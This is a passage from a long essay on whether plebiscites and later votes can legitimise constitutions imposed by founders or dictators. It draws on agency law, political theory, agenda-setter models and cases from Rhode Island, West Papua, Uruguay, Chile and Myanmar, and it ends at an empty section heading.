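Those who think a vote can authorise only the future will find their whole position in this judgment. If a constitution creates the people who approve it, that people did not yet exist to authorise the founders, and a later vote cannot change this. They can still make their own agreement, starting on the day of the vote.

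American law requires the principal to have existed when the agent acted, but not to have had legal capacity then, so an adult can ratify a deal that someone made for her when she was a child. English law requires capacity both when the agent acts and when the principal ratifies. DeMott suspects that English lawyers were thinking mainly of companies, and she finds the English rule hard to justify for human beings. Legislatures can also make exceptions to the requirement that the principal already existed. A Canadian federal statute lets a new company adopt a written contract made before its incorporation, and then treats the company as if it had existed on the date of the contract. But the Canadian legislature existed before the company, and a people founding a state usually has no legislature above it to grant the same power.

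### Did the people exist before the founding?

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau separated the forming of a people from the making of its laws. Individuals become a single body through a compact, and that body then decides how to live through legislation. He wanted the laws drafted by a lawgiver, a wise outsider with no office in the state, because a new people does not yet have the public spirit that comes from living under good laws. The draft became law only after a free vote, though Rousseau allowed that silence could also count as consent if the people were free to object. He also thought that timing distinguished a lawgiver from a tyrant, since usurpers choose moments of public terror to pass laws that people would refuse in calmer times.

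The Philadelphia convention fits this description fairly well, but Bonaparte, who was already governing when the French voted on his constitution, does not.

Rousseau's answer moves the difficulty back to the compact that forms the people. In a later chapter, he says this compact must be unanimous. If someone refuses, the others can still make it, but that person stays outside it as one of the "foreigners among citizens" (Standard Ebooks edition). Once the state exists, living there counts as consent. Rousseau limits this to free states in a footnote, because poverty or force may keep a man in other countries against his will. He therefore largely avoids Hume's objection that a poor artisan cannot afford to leave. But Rousseau gives no example of a people that formed in this way.

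In *On Revolution*, Arendt saw the same circle in every modern founding. People who meet to constitute a government "have no authority to do what they have set out to achieve", since only the constitution could give it to them. The philosopher Jacques Derrida took this further in a lecture at the University of Virginia in 1976, the bicentenary of the Declaration of Independence. Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013) quotes his formula: "The signature invents the signer". He argued that the signers acted as representatives of the American people, but no independent American people existed until the Declaration took effect, so the signers drew their right to sign from the document they were signing.

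Kitus (2021), in *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida*, explains that Derrida had the future perfect tense in mind. Once the signers have signed, they will have had the right to sign. The promoters in *Kelner* made much the same argument in court and lost. Derrida thought better drafting could not have removed the difficulty, because a declaration of this kind works only if it stays unclear whether it reports that a people is free or makes it free. He also thought that the appeals to God and nature help to hide the gap.

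Arendt wished the Americans had left those appeals out. According to the Hannah Arendt Center's summary of the debate, *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013), she admired the words "we hold" because they record people making a promise to one another, with no higher authority behind it. Honig (1991), in *Declarations of Independence*, thinks Arendt dismissed the appeals too easily. A promise binds only people who already share the practice of promising, so they must have something in common before the founding. Honig still prefers Arendt's idea of an authority that people can go on contesting afterwards. *Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* answers Derrida by treating the Declaration as a perlocutionary act, meaning something a speaker brings about in the hearers, such as persuading them. On this reading, the Declaration helped to form a people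 through its effects. If so, the American people came into existence gradually, and no single signature or vote created it.

Much of the paradox comes from using "the people" to mean both the legal body that a constitution defines and the inhabitants, who exist before the constitution does. The farmers of Massachusetts, for example, already had town meetings in 1775. Arendt herself supplies the best evidence for this reply. The delegates who wrote the state constitutions took their authority from existing townships, counties and districts, and the break with England removed the colonies' governors but not their assemblies. Settlers in Connecticut had agreed on their own plan of government in 1639, and a royal charter confirmed it in 1662. In 1776 the state removed the king's authority from the charter and kept the rest almost unchanged as its constitution. Connecticut in 1776 was therefore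 much more like the young woman coming of age than like the hotel company.

Arendt thought the French of 1789 had no such organisation, because their old assemblies rested on privilege. She exaggerated, since villagers all over France met that spring to write down their grievances and choose delegates. Most populations can act together before they have a constitution, so there is usually somebody who could have authorised a founding at the time and can approve it later.

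This reply shows that the inhabitants existed, but not which of them made up one people. In 1639, Connecticut had both its towns and the Native nations whose land the towns stood on.

### Parliaments without a king

England twice tried to make an irregular assembly lawful from its first day. Only the Crown could summon a parliament, by sending out writs. In the spring of 1660, eleven years after the execution of Charles I, there was no king to send them, and by early 1689 James II had fled. Both times voters elected an assembly anyway, now known as a convention parliament, and it settled the succession. Charles II in 1660, and William and Mary in 1689, then assented to statutes declaring these assemblies true parliaments despite the missing writs.

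Charles II could give this assent with some plausibility, because he claimed the crown by birth and not from the assembly. William and Mary, however, owed their crown to the body whose status they were confirming. Contemporaries noticed the circularity, and the next parliament, which met in 1690 on royal writs, passed another act to confirm what the Convention had done. Bishop Gilbert Burnet recalled that in the House of Lords debate the Tories offered to make the Convention's acts valid for the future, but would not declare that they had been law from the start. The Tories lost, and the final text says that the acts "were and are" laws of the kingdom.

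The Tories had the stronger logical argument, since the parliament of 1690 was summoned by the same two monarchs and so its own authority depended on the Convention it was trying to validate. Their opponents had a practical reason to insist that the acts of 1689 had been law from the start, because otherwise anyone who had collected a tax under them had taken other people's money without authority. The retrospective validation worked because English judges and officials were willing to treat the Convention as a parliament. A legal system can treat past acts as lawful, and sometimes it should, to protect people who relied on the rules they were given.

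Backdating a government's authority can also hurt people. After the Restoration, English law dated Charles II's reign from his father's death in January 1649, so the statutes of 1660 are dated to the twelfth year of his reign. Sir Henry Vane, who had been a leading politician of the republic, pleaded at his treason trial in 1662 that he had obeyed the only government there was. The judges replied that Charles had been king the whole time, and Vane was executed that June.

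### Rhode Island's rival electorates

Rhode Island joined the union reluctantly and kept its royal charter of 1663 as its constitution. To vote, a man had to own land worth $134 or be the eldest son of someone who did, and by 1840 this rule excluded most of the state's adult men. The landowners' legislature would not change it. In 1841 reformers led by a lawyer, Thomas Dorr, elected a convention without the legislature's permission and wrote a new constitution. That December they invited all adult white male citizens to vote on it, and announced a result of 13,944 in favour and 52 against.

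The Dorrites' opponents, who mostly stayed away, said that private citizens had no right to hold such a vote. The Dorrites had a good answer, which was that a majority of the state's adult male citizens had voted yes by their count. These included nearly 5,000 men who could already vote under the charter, which they said was a majority of that group too. If both figures were right, it did not matter which electorate was the proper one. But the Dorrites had counted the votes themselves, with no opponents there to check.

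The charter government refused to give up power. In the spring of 1842 Dorr, whom his supporters had elected governor, tried and failed to seize the state arsenal, and the government declared martial law. Militiamen broke into the house of a Dorrite named Martin Luther, who sued them for trespass. His claim depended on whether the government that had sent them was still the lawful one.

In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), the United States Supreme Court refused to decide the question. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that such questions were for Congress and the president. He pointed out that if the charter government had lost its legal existence with the vote of 1841, every tax it had since collected and every sentence its courts had passed would be void. He also asked how a court could count the majority, since it would first have to know who was entitled to vote on a new constitution, and the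 only existing law on the subject gave the vote to landowners. The Dorrites were asking judges to replace that rule with one that had no legal source.

The Dorrites also could not simply reply that everyone bound by a constitution should vote on it, because they had not let everyone vote. Their convention rejected an appeal from Black Rhode Islanders to remove the word "white" from the voting qualifications. Many Black men then sided with the charter government and served in its militia. In November 1842 that government proposed its own constitution, which gave Black men the vote but required citizens born abroad to own land. The Dorrites stayed home, and it passed by about 7,000 votes to 51. Within a year, Rhode Islanders had approved two constitutions almost unanimously, each of which gave the vote to men the other excluded.

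No vote can settle who should take part in it, but some electorates are better than others. If everyone the new rules will govern can vote, the fewest people can complain that others decided for them. When it is unclear who should be included, a result that would hold under every plausible electorate, as the Dorrites claimed theirs would, is much stronger than one that depends on the organiser's choice.

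### West Papua in 1969

The dispute over West Papua was about which people its inhabitants belonged to. The Netherlands kept the western half of New Guinea when it recognised Indonesia's independence in 1949, but Indonesia claimed the territory. Under a 1962 agreement, the Dutch handed it to the United Nations, which passed it to Indonesia in May 1963. In return, Indonesia promised the inhabitants an act of free choice before the end of 1969, in which all adults could take part. Indonesia then governed for six years, during which it abolished the partly elected council the Dutch had set up and restricted political activity.

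In July and August 1969 just over a thousand delegates met in eight local assemblies to decide, for about 800,000 people, whether to stay with Indonesia. Indonesian officials had organised the selection of the delegates and asked them to reach a consensus by discussion instead of casting ballots. All eight assemblies chose unanimously to stay. The UN's representative, Fernando Ortiz Sanz, reported reservations about whether Papuans had enjoyed the freedom of speech, movement and assembly that the agreement guaranteed. In November the General Assembly took note of the result by 84 votes to none, with 30 abstentions.

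Nine years earlier, in Resolution 1541, the Assembly had set out how a dependent territory might properly join an existing state. The territory should already have free political institutions. Its people should know how their status would change and express their wishes through an impartial and democratic process based on universal adult suffrage. These conditions are close to those for ratification in private law, which are capacity, knowledge and freedom from pressure. The Act of Free Choice plainly failed the suffrage condition, and Ortiz Sanz's reservations suggest that it failed others.

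Indonesia argued that direct voting was impracticable because the terrain was difficult and few people had been to school. But in 1964 Australia had held an election with universal suffrage in the eastern half of the same island, where the mountains were similar. Indonesia's more serious argument was that West Papua had been part of Indonesia since the declaration of independence in 1945, so the resolution on joining another state did not apply, and the people in question were the Indonesians as a whole. Many former colonies kept their colonial borders without asking each region, and an international order in which every region could reopen the matter would be hard to run. Yet Indonesia had agreed in 1962 that the Papuans should choose, so it could not fairly treat their answer as settled before they gave it.

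Sanjaume-Calvet, in *Statehood, referendums, and the plebiscitarian myth*, sorts independence votes by who calls them and whether they take place before or after a new authority is in control. South Sudan's 2011 vote confirmed a status that the parties had negotiated. Crimea's 2014 vote was held with Russian support in territory that separatists already controlled. The Papuan vote resembled South Sudan's on paper because it followed an international agreement, but in practice it was closer to Crimea's, since the state that wanted a yes was already in control.

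### What a majority can forgive

If Indonesia held a free vote in West Papua now and won, it would gain an authority there that the delegates of 1969 could not give it. The new vote would not make the 1969 vote free, but it would not need to. Voters could approve the laws already in force, which would give those laws a better basis from that day on, much as the hotel company could have made its own contract for the wine.

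Authority that begins with a vote can also end. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a principal may withdraw an ordinary agent's authority at any time, even after agreeing not to. By contrast, the voters asked to approve Napoleon's hereditary Empire had no regular means of withdrawing their permission.

The fourth view goes too far if it means that a vote can do nothing about the past. Company law offers a closer comparison than the aunt and her horse, because shareholders decide as a group. Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that shareholders who know all the facts and are under no pressure can cleanse a director's disloyalty by approving it. They give up a complaint about how he managed their common business. In the same way, voters can probably drop the public's complaint that a founder governed for a year without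 permission, or that he spent the treasury's money. They cannot drop the claims of individuals he robbed, imprisoned or exiled, such as the fisherman who lost his boat to the harbourmaster.

The dead cannot drop their claims against the founders. The judges in *Kelner* mentioned that an administrator can adopt earlier acts done on behalf of a dead person's estate, to protect the property. Heirs can settle a claim for a stolen house on similar grounds. But these powers cover only property, and nobody inherits the right to say that the killing was acceptable. A vote held a generation later is weaker still, because many voters were not born when the founders took power, and some of those who suffered most are not there to vote.

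Survivors who opposed the founding may support the regime without forgiving it. A republican whom Louis-Napoleon's commissions had deported to Algeria in 1852 could have come home, watched the Empire grow milder, and voted yes in 1870 because he preferred reform to another revolution. He would have helped to authorise the government of 1870, but it would still have owed him redress for his deportation.

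## What happens if the answer is no

The deported republican who voted yes in 1870 expected a no to bring another revolution. If he had expected it to bring a free election, he might have voted no without changing his opinion of the Empire. How much his vote authorised therefore depends partly on what he thought would happen if the no side won.

Locke came close to this point in his chapter on conquest. He wrote that no government has a right to obedience from people who have not freely consented to it. Their consent can't be presumed until they are in "a full state of liberty to chuse their government and governors", or at least live under laws that they or their representatives freely accepted, with their property secure. Until then, the descendants of a conquered people may throw off the regime whenever they can. Locke applied this to Greek Christians, whom the Ottomans had ruled for more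 than two centuries. In his view, whatever a conqueror forces people to say or do doesn't count as consent, just as a man who hands his purse to a thief with a pistol still owns the money.

Locke's condition suggests a test with two parts. The first is whether people could have refused, meaning that they could vote no safely and the government would have counted their votes honestly and obeyed the result. The second is the reversion point, meaning what would have happened, or what voters expected to happen, if the answer had been no. The Massachusetts towns in 1778 could fall back on their adapted colonial charter, while the French ballot of 1800 specified no alternative.

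A bad reversion point, the outcome that follows a no vote, can leave voters with little choice even when the ballot is secret and the officials are honest, so it is easier to overlook than a rigged count.

### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how a reversion point affects a vote. They had in mind American districts where an official, whom they call the agenda setter, proposes a budget that residents can only accept or reject. The official might be a school superintendent. If residents reject the budget, spending goes to the reversion point, a level that the law has fixed in advance, perhaps last year's budget or nothing. Since nobody else can put a proposal on the ballot, residents cannot hold out for the budget they most want.

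The same reasoning applies to a constitution. Imagine a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how much power a constitution gives the ruler. A voter's favourite constitution is at point *v* and the reversion point is at *q*. She accepts any proposal that is no further from *v* than *q* is. If *q* is below *v* and the ruler wants as much power as possible, he can go as far above her favourite as the reversion point is below it. The most he can get is *v* + (*v* − *q*), or 2*v* − *q*. For a voter whose favourite is 50, this gives:

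| Reversion point | Distance from the voter's favourite | Most power the ruler can win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 45 | 5 | 55 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

The reversion point might be 10 if the old government has collapsed and nobody else could keep order, or 45 if a workable older constitution would stay in force. The voter has the same opinions and votes freely in both cases, but the ruler gets 90 in the first and 55 in the second. With many such voters, the one in the middle decides, because everyone who wants a stronger ruler than she does will also vote yes. A ruler who controls both the proposal and the reversion point can therefore win a free vote on almost anything if he can make refusal bad enough.

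The formula assumes that the voter minds a ruler who is ten points too strong as much as one who is ten points too weak. Romer and Rosenthal do not need this assumption for their general result, that a worse fall-back lets the proposer get more. They illustrate it with a highway department that has to demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new bridge that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one so expensive that they would all have preferred a cheaper one.

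It also follows that voters may do better when an official can levy some tax without asking them. If he needs their approval for every dollar, a no vote closes the schools, and he can use that threat to win a budget much larger than they want. In Oregon until 1987, a school district that lost a budget vote often fell back to little or nothing. From 1987 to 1990, a safety net guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that the guarantee sharply limited officials' ability to use the fall-back as a threat.

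The model assumes a single vote on a single scale, in which everyone takes part and knows what will follow a no. It also assumes that the law sets the fall-back and the proposer cannot change it. This is often false after a coup, because the man who wrote the question will still command the army after the vote, which leaves voters in a worse position than in Oregon. The model also assumes that the proposer knows what voters will accept, so he never loses. Real rulers sometimes guess wrong, although autocrats very rarely lose votes of this kind.

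Repeated voting can help the proposer even more than a single vote, although voters can reject a bad offer and wait for a better one, because each proposal that passes becomes the fall-back for the next. Suppose three districts hold 30 coins each and their ruler holds 10. He proposes to take everything from the first district, give the other two 31 each and keep 38. Two districts gain, so it passes. His next proposal gives the districts 1, 0 and 32, and again two gain. A third gives them 2, 1 and 0, and leaves him with 97.

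*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a large class of problems, including the division of money, a proposer who can keep making offers gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even if voters look ahead when deciding whether to refuse an offer. The paper models legislatures, but Napoleon's plebiscites followed a similar sequence, because each one started from the power he had gained since the last.

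### Uruguay in 1980

Uruguay's armed forces took control in June 1973 with the help of the elected president, Juan María Bordaberry, and removed him three years later. In 1980 they wanted voters to approve a constitution that would give their power a legal form. Amnesty International (1981) recorded that a committee of officers drafted it in secret and that the authorities briefly detained several politicians who had asked for the parties to take part. The country had more than 1,200 political prisoners at the time.

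The draft would have restored elections, but under a National Security Council that the military controlled. The presidential election planned for 1981 would have had a single candidate, whom the armed forces had to approve. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Uruguay*, written before the vote, noted that the plan also ratified every legal and administrative act of the government since 1973, including one that had stripped many thousands of people of their political rights for fifteen years. A yes vote would therefore have approved both what the government had already done and its plans for the future, as in France in 1851.

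Officials also announced a reversion point, saying that a no vote would delay the return of even limited democracy and that they would interpret it as a preference for the existing regime. The Commission objected that voters could choose only between two versions of the same government. The yes campaign argued that only approval would get the soldiers back to barracks, according to the encyclopedia entry *Uruguay, Plebiscites*.

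The campaign was short and very unequal. In *Uruguay, 1980-1981*, Gonzalez describes massive official propaganda that equated a no vote with communism. Most of the capital's newspapers and television stations supported the draft. But in the final weeks the government allowed some opposing views and let members of the Colorado party, one of the two traditional parties, publish a weekly against it. The ballots were fair. Both had the same neutral text and differed only in a large "YES" or "NO", whereas in Chile the government's ballot had displayed the national flag.

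On 30 November, 87 per cent of registered voters took part, and 57 per cent of the valid ballots were no votes. Those no votes came from a little under half of all registered voters. Hardly anyone had expected this result. Carlos Martínez Moreno, a Uruguayan criminologist living in Mexico, had predicted that if the dictatorship lacked votes, it would change the figures.

The result is puzzling on the scale from 0 to 100. If unlimited military rule is at 95 and the draft is at 85, a voter who prefers 50 should accept the draft as a small improvement. Handelman, in *Politics and Plebiscites*, suggests that one reason so many refused was that the government could not convince them that handing power to a nominally elected civilian would be more than cosmetic. If the draft was really at 95 too, they lost nothing by rejecting it. They may also have doubted what the generals said would follow a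 no vote, and hoped that a public defeat would weaken the regime.

The generals admitted defeat at once. Gonzalez thinks Uruguay's long civilian tradition had influenced its officers, who saw themselves as defending the whole nation and would have found it hard to falsify its answer. They also governed as a committee in which no single general could impose his own plan, so the rival factions could accept the voters as an arbiter. Rilla (1997), in *Uruguay 1980*, leaves open whether the generals respected the result out of weakness or because they still shared the country's idea of what made a government legitimate.

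The junta stayed in power for more than four years after losing. Romero's *Plebiscitos y reglas de juego en la transición a la democracia* describes a struggle between officers who wanted to continue towards elections and others who wanted to drop democracy from the timetable. In 1981 the junta chose General Gregorio Álvarez as president and announced a new schedule, with party primaries in 1982, national elections in 1984 and a civilian government by March 1985. It largely kept to this schedule, but barred two leading opposition candidates, Wilson Ferreira and Líber Seregni, from standing in 1984.

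Katz (2024), in *No Higher Law*, treats the vote as the founding moment of Uruguay's return to democracy. Few people would have trusted a yes after that campaign, but the no is much easier to believe because nearly all the pressure was to vote yes.

Uruguayans could refuse, then, but they learned this only after the vote. Locke's test requires people to know that they can refuse. If the draft had passed because people believed Martínez Moreno and thought voting no was pointless, their yes would not have been a free choice, even though the generals were privately willing to accept defeat.

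### Chile from 1978 to 2023

General Augusto Pinochet, who took power in Chile in a coup on 11 September 1973, won the first two votes he called. In January 1978 he asked Chileans to support him against an alleged threat from abroad. Penadés and Velasco (2023), in *The Effect of Referendums on Autocratic Survival*, say the vote was partly meant to raise him above the other commanders in the junta.

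In 1980 Pinochet held a vote on a new constitution, choosing the seventh anniversary of the coup as the date. The military had destroyed Chile's electoral rolls, so people voted by showing an identity card, and officials inked their thumbs to stop them from voting twice. Without rolls, nobody could check the number of votes against the number of voters. Officials also counted blank ballots as yes votes, and announced 67 per cent in favour. Romero compares this with the Uruguayan result to measure how much support each regime had, but the Chilean figure is a poor basis for the comparison because nobody could check it.

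The constitution kept Pinochet in office until 1989. It banned parties of the Marxist left and gave a National Security Council and a Constitutional Tribunal powers to restrain elected politicians. It also required the commanders of the armed forces and the police to nominate one candidate in 1988 for another eight years as president, whom voters would accept or reject. If they rejected the candidate, Pinochet would stay for one more year, during which the country would hold competitive elections for president and Congress.

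In 1988, unlike in 1980, voters knew that a no would bring a free election. Pinochet's opponents had to decide whether to take part under a constitution they thought illegitimate. In 1984 Patricio Aylwin, a leading Christian Democrat, had proposed setting aside the question of its legitimacy and accepting it as a fact. Conditions for the vote slowly improved. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 1985 that an independent electoral court must supervise it, new voter rolls opened in 1987, and each side received fifteen minutes of television a night.

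On 5 October 1988 about 56 per cent of valid votes rejected Pinochet, the only candidate. That night, before the government had conceded, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the no had won. As in Uruguay, it helped that other generals besides the ruler had a say.

The voters had removed Pinochet, but the new president would still have to govern under his constitution. The government and the opposition negotiated 54 amendments, which ended the ban on Marxist parties, increased the number of elected senators and weakened the military's majority on the National Security Council. In July 1989 voters approved them with about nine in ten valid votes.

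In 1989, Chileans approved amendments to the 1980 constitution by a large majority in a free vote. The vote authorised those changes, but it is very weak evidence that Chileans accepted the rest of the constitution, and a poor basis for saying they ratified the whole. A no would have left the original text in force without the amendments, so even someone who detested the entire constitution had every reason to vote yes.

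Aylwin became president in March 1990. Congress kept amending the constitution, and in 2005 it removed the unelected senators and most of the military's other privileges. President Ricardo Lagos then replaced Pinochet's signature on the text with his own. After huge protests in 2019, the main parties agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution, and in October 2020 about 78 per cent voted yes.

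Chile's elected convention, in which the left was strong, wrote a long draft constitution that would have changed the political system considerably. In September 2022, with voting compulsory, 62 per cent rejected it. An elected council dominated by the right then wrote a more conservative draft, and about 56 per cent rejected that in December 2023. Under the rules for both votes, the existing constitution would stay in force if the answer was no.

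Congress had also made rejecting the first draft less risky for voters who wanted moderate change. In August 2022, weeks before the vote, it lowered the majority needed to amend the old constitution to four-sevenths of each chamber. These voters could now reject the draft with more hope of getting moderate change another way. This cannot explain the whole margin, but it moved the reversion point closer to what many voters wanted. Under the model, such voters should then accept a narrower range of drafts.

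### Does keeping a text by default ratify it?

By the end of 2023, Chileans had twice declined, in free votes, to replace the constitution. Its defenders can argue that Chileans, who were unable to refuse it in 1980, have now had the chance to get rid of it and have kept it.

But neither vote was about whether voters wanted to keep the old constitution. Suppose a voter's favourite constitution is at 50 on a scale from left to right, the old text is at 60, and the two drafts are at 20 and 80. She rejects both drafts because each is 30 points away from her and the old text is only 10 away. She would still vote to replace the old text with anything between 40 and 60. The two rejections show that a majority preferred the old text to each draft, but it was not the same majority each time, since many people on the left voted for the first draft and against the second. Only the 2020 vote was about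 whether to keep the old constitution, and a majority chose to replace it.

The old constitution was the fallback only because Pinochet had put it into force four decades earlier. If keeping a text by default counted as ratifying it, a founder could impose a constitution and then wait for his opponents to disagree about what should replace it. They usually will, because agreeing that a constitution is bad is much easier than agreeing on another.

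After the two rejections, Chileans can no longer say that they aren't allowed to replace Pinochet's constitution, which was true for many years. Elected politicians have also amended it over decades, and the text in force is now very different from the one he imposed. If Chileans go on living under it while free to change it, that will be evidence that they accept it, as it was in West Germany, but it will not be a ratification.

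### Hard situations and threats

Someone may object that this test is too demanding. If a bad reversion point makes approval worthless, hardly any constitution has had meaningful approval, because people seldom write constitutions when the existing arrangements are working well. American voters in 1788, for example, heard that the union would fall apart without the Constitution, and many of them had reason to believe it.

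In ordinary life, consent can be valid even when the alternative is bad. A patient who agrees to an operation because she will otherwise die has consented to it. Locke's traveller, who hands over his purse with a pistol at his chest, has not consented. Both face death, but the thief is threatening to kill the traveller, while the surgeon did not cause the disease and will not make it worse if the patient refuses.

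A proposer therefore makes a threat when he would cause the bad outcome himself and has no right to do so. The second condition matters because some proposers may fairly announce what they will do if they lose. In 1969 Charles de Gaulle told the French that he would resign if they rejected his reforms of the Senate and the regions. Voters rejected the reforms, and he resigned the next day. His announcement was not a threat, because he was entitled to leave office. Uruguay's generals said that a no would delay elections. The delay would have been their own decision, and they owed the country those elections whether or not voters approved their constitution. The trade threat against Rhode Island in 1790 is harder to classify, because the two sides disagreed about whether the other states still owed it free trade.

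Some proposers make no threat but profit from a danger they created earlier. Louis-Napoleon did not have to threaten civil war in 1851, because many voters already feared that a no would bring one. But his own coup had helped create that danger by leaving no obvious government to replace him. A proposer should not be able to win consent by offering protection from a danger he created, even if nobody else can provide it.

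A proposer who did nothing to cause the danger can still exploit it. Suppose a storm breaks an island's sea wall, and only the harbourmaster knows how to rebuild it. He offers to do so if the islanders make him governor for life. He has threatened nobody, and they may be wise to accept. An English court faced a similar bargain in 1903, when a ship was dragging its anchors towards another vessel and the master of a tug demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but the court later set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200, which it thought fair. By the same reasoning, the islanders' vote could authorise the harbourmaster to direct labour and spend money until the wall was finished, but it would be a weak basis for ruling them for the rest of his life.

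Voters often cannot tell whether a ruler is predicting trouble he cannot prevent or threatening trouble he plans to cause, particularly when he says that the army or his own followers will riot if he loses. His actions before the vote give them some evidence, such as whether he publicly orders his officers to obey either result and whether he leaves in place a government that could carry on without him.

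The Federalists of 1788 warned of disaster if the Constitution was rejected, but the Confederation Congress was still sitting while the states voted, so the Constitution's opponents could see for themselves how badly it was working. They could argue that the warnings were exaggerated, and the warnings did not persuade North Carolina's convention. Uruguayans in 1980 had no comparable evidence, because it was up to the generals whether their warning came true.

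## What a large yes vote proves

Even when voters know what would follow a no vote, everyone else learns how they voted from an announced total. A large yes total is evidence that people endorse the regime, but that evidence is weaker the more likely the same total would have been if they did not.

Suppose the harbourmaster who seized power on the island announces that 90 per cent of the islanders have voted for him. A sailor who lands the next day has no idea whether most of them really endorse him, so he gives it even odds. The sailor then estimates how probable such a result would be if most islanders endorsed the harbourmaster, and how probable if they did not. If the guards stayed at home, opponents campaigned and both sides watched the count, he might put these at 0.8 and 0.05. The result is then 16 times as likely if most islanders endorse the harbourmaster, so the sailor's even odds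 become 16 to 1, and the probability he gives to majority endorsement rises from 50 to 94 per cent.

If the guards watched each islander vote and then counted the ballots themselves, a 90 per cent yes was likely either way. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio is 1.14, so the same result raises the sailor's belief only from 50 to 53 per cent.

The two votes would have these effects on people who started with different opinions:

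| Belief before the vote that most islanders endorse him | After the free vote | After the controlled vote |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 22% |
| 50% | 94% | 53% |
| 80% | 98% | 82% |

The free vote leads both a sceptic and a supporter to think that most islanders probably endorse the harbourmaster, but the controlled vote leaves them disagreeing almost as much as they did before it.

A ratio close to 1 means that the vote gives little reason to change one's mind, not that people oppose the regime. Repeating the controlled vote doesn't help much. Ten independent results with a ratio of 1.14 would together raise belief from 50 to 79 per cent, but ten votes under the same guards are not independent, because whatever distorted the first probably distorted the rest.

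### Why people say yes when they mean no

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran gave the name "preference falsification" to pretending in public to support something for fear of the consequences of dissent. Those consequences may include prison, but also a lost job or a neighbour's suspicion.

Kuran uses an example of ten people who differ in how many others must be protesting openly before they join. One person will protest alone. The second and third will join once 20 per cent of the group is protesting, the fourth needs 30 per cent, the fifth 40 and so on, and the tenth will never protest. A single protester is only 10 per cent of the group, so nobody joins him. If the second person becomes slightly bolder and needs only 10 per cent, she joins, which brings in the third, then the fourth, and so on. Nine of the ten end up protesting, although only one person's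 attitude has changed, and only a little.

East Germany came close to this in 1989. That May, officials reported that almost 99 per cent of voters had supported the single list of candidates in local elections. Voters approved the list by folding the ballot and dropping it in the box, and anyone who went into the booth to cross out names drew attention. Activists who watched the counts found many more no votes than officials reported, but even by their figures the great majority had voted yes. In the free election of March 1990, the renamed ruling party won 16 per cent. False counting explains only a small part of the difference, and some of the rest came from people who changed their minds as the regime fell.

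Penadés and Velasco find that dictatorships that hold plebiscites tend to last longer, and argue that a successful plebiscite leads people to falsify their preferences and makes it harder for opponents to act together. An opponent who hears that nine in ten of his neighbours voted yes may conclude that he is nearly alone and keep quiet. His silence is then partly a result of the announcement, so it cannot independently confirm that the announcement was true.

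A secret ballot reduces this pressure if voters trust it, and open voting increases it. A ban on campaigning for a no vote, or restrictions like those Thailand's junta imposed in 2016, will instead lead some voters to say yes sincerely because they have never heard the objections. Others will stay home because they think nobody else objects.

If the government controls the count, voters' opinions may not matter, as when Lucien Bonaparte's ministry inflated the total in 1800. A boycott can make the percentage misleading even when officials count honestly. Suppose 300 of 1,000 voters support the regime and all of them vote, while 630 of the 700 opponents stay at home. The result is 300 to 70, or 81 per cent yes, although only 30 per cent of voters support the regime. Turnout is therefore more informative than the percentage of yes votes in a boycotted vote, but officials can falsify it just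 as easily.

### Votes of 99 per cent

Qvortrup, O'Leary and Wintrobe (2018), in *Explaining the Paradox of Plebiscites*, asked why dictators hold votes that they are certain to win. They analysed 162 referendums in autocratic and unfree states between 1800 and 2012 to find where yes votes of 99 per cent tended to occur. Such results were associated with high ethnic fractionalisation, which researchers usually measure as the chance that two randomly chosen people belong to different ethnic groups. They were also partly associated with sultanistic regimes, in which one man runs the state as if it were his own property, and were generally absent from communist states.

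Near-unanimous results were more common where populations were more ethnically divided, even though groups with different languages, regions and interests should find it harder to agree. The pattern is easier to explain by what rulers wanted to announce, or could make people do, than by what voters thought.

The study compares unfree states with one another, so it doesn't show that every 99 per cent result is false, or that a lower one is genuine. East Germany reported about 94 per cent for a new constitution in 1968, and that figure deserves no more trust than a 99 per cent result would.

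Free voters do occasionally come close to unanimity. In June 1905 Norway's parliament declared the country's union with Sweden dissolved, without Sweden's agreement. In August Norwegian men approved the dissolution by 368,208 votes to 184, a higher percentage than Bonaparte claimed in 1800. But good evidence from outside the count supports the Norwegian result. Women could not vote, so more than 240,000 of them signed petitions supporting the dissolution. In November the government asked voters to approve a Danish prince as king, and about one in five voted no. Voters were evidently willing to oppose the government, so the August result reflected how few of them were against dissolution.

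### Myanmar in 2008

Myanmar's generals lost the 1990 election to the National League for Democracy, Aung San Suu Kyi's party, and refused to hand over power. In 2008 they proposed a constitution that reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the armed forces. Amendments would need more than three-quarters of the votes, so the army could block any change. The League asked people to vote no. The junta had set prison terms of up to three years for speeches or leaflets that disturbed the vote, and the police arrested people who campaigned against the draft.

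On 2 May, Cyclone Nargis struck the Irrawaddy delta and Yangon, leaving about 138,000 people dead or missing. The junta went ahead with the vote on 10 May in most of the country, but delayed it until 24 May in 47 of the worst-hit townships, where people had lost their homes. On 15 May, nine days before those townships voted, it announced that the constitution had passed. It later reported a 93 per cent turnout in the delayed vote. The final national figures were 92 per cent yes on a turnout of 98 per cent.

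These figures would be surprising even if most people had supported the constitution, because so many survivors had more urgent things to do than vote. They are also hard to reconcile with the elections before and after the vote. The League won about four-fifths of the seats in 1990 and almost the same share of the elected seats in 2015. It also helped collect about five million signatures in 2014 against the army's veto over amendments.

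A supporter of the National League for Democracy might have voted yes in Myanmar's 2008 constitutional referendum without endorsing the generals, because a flawed constitution with elections looked better than direct military rule.

### Guinea in 2025

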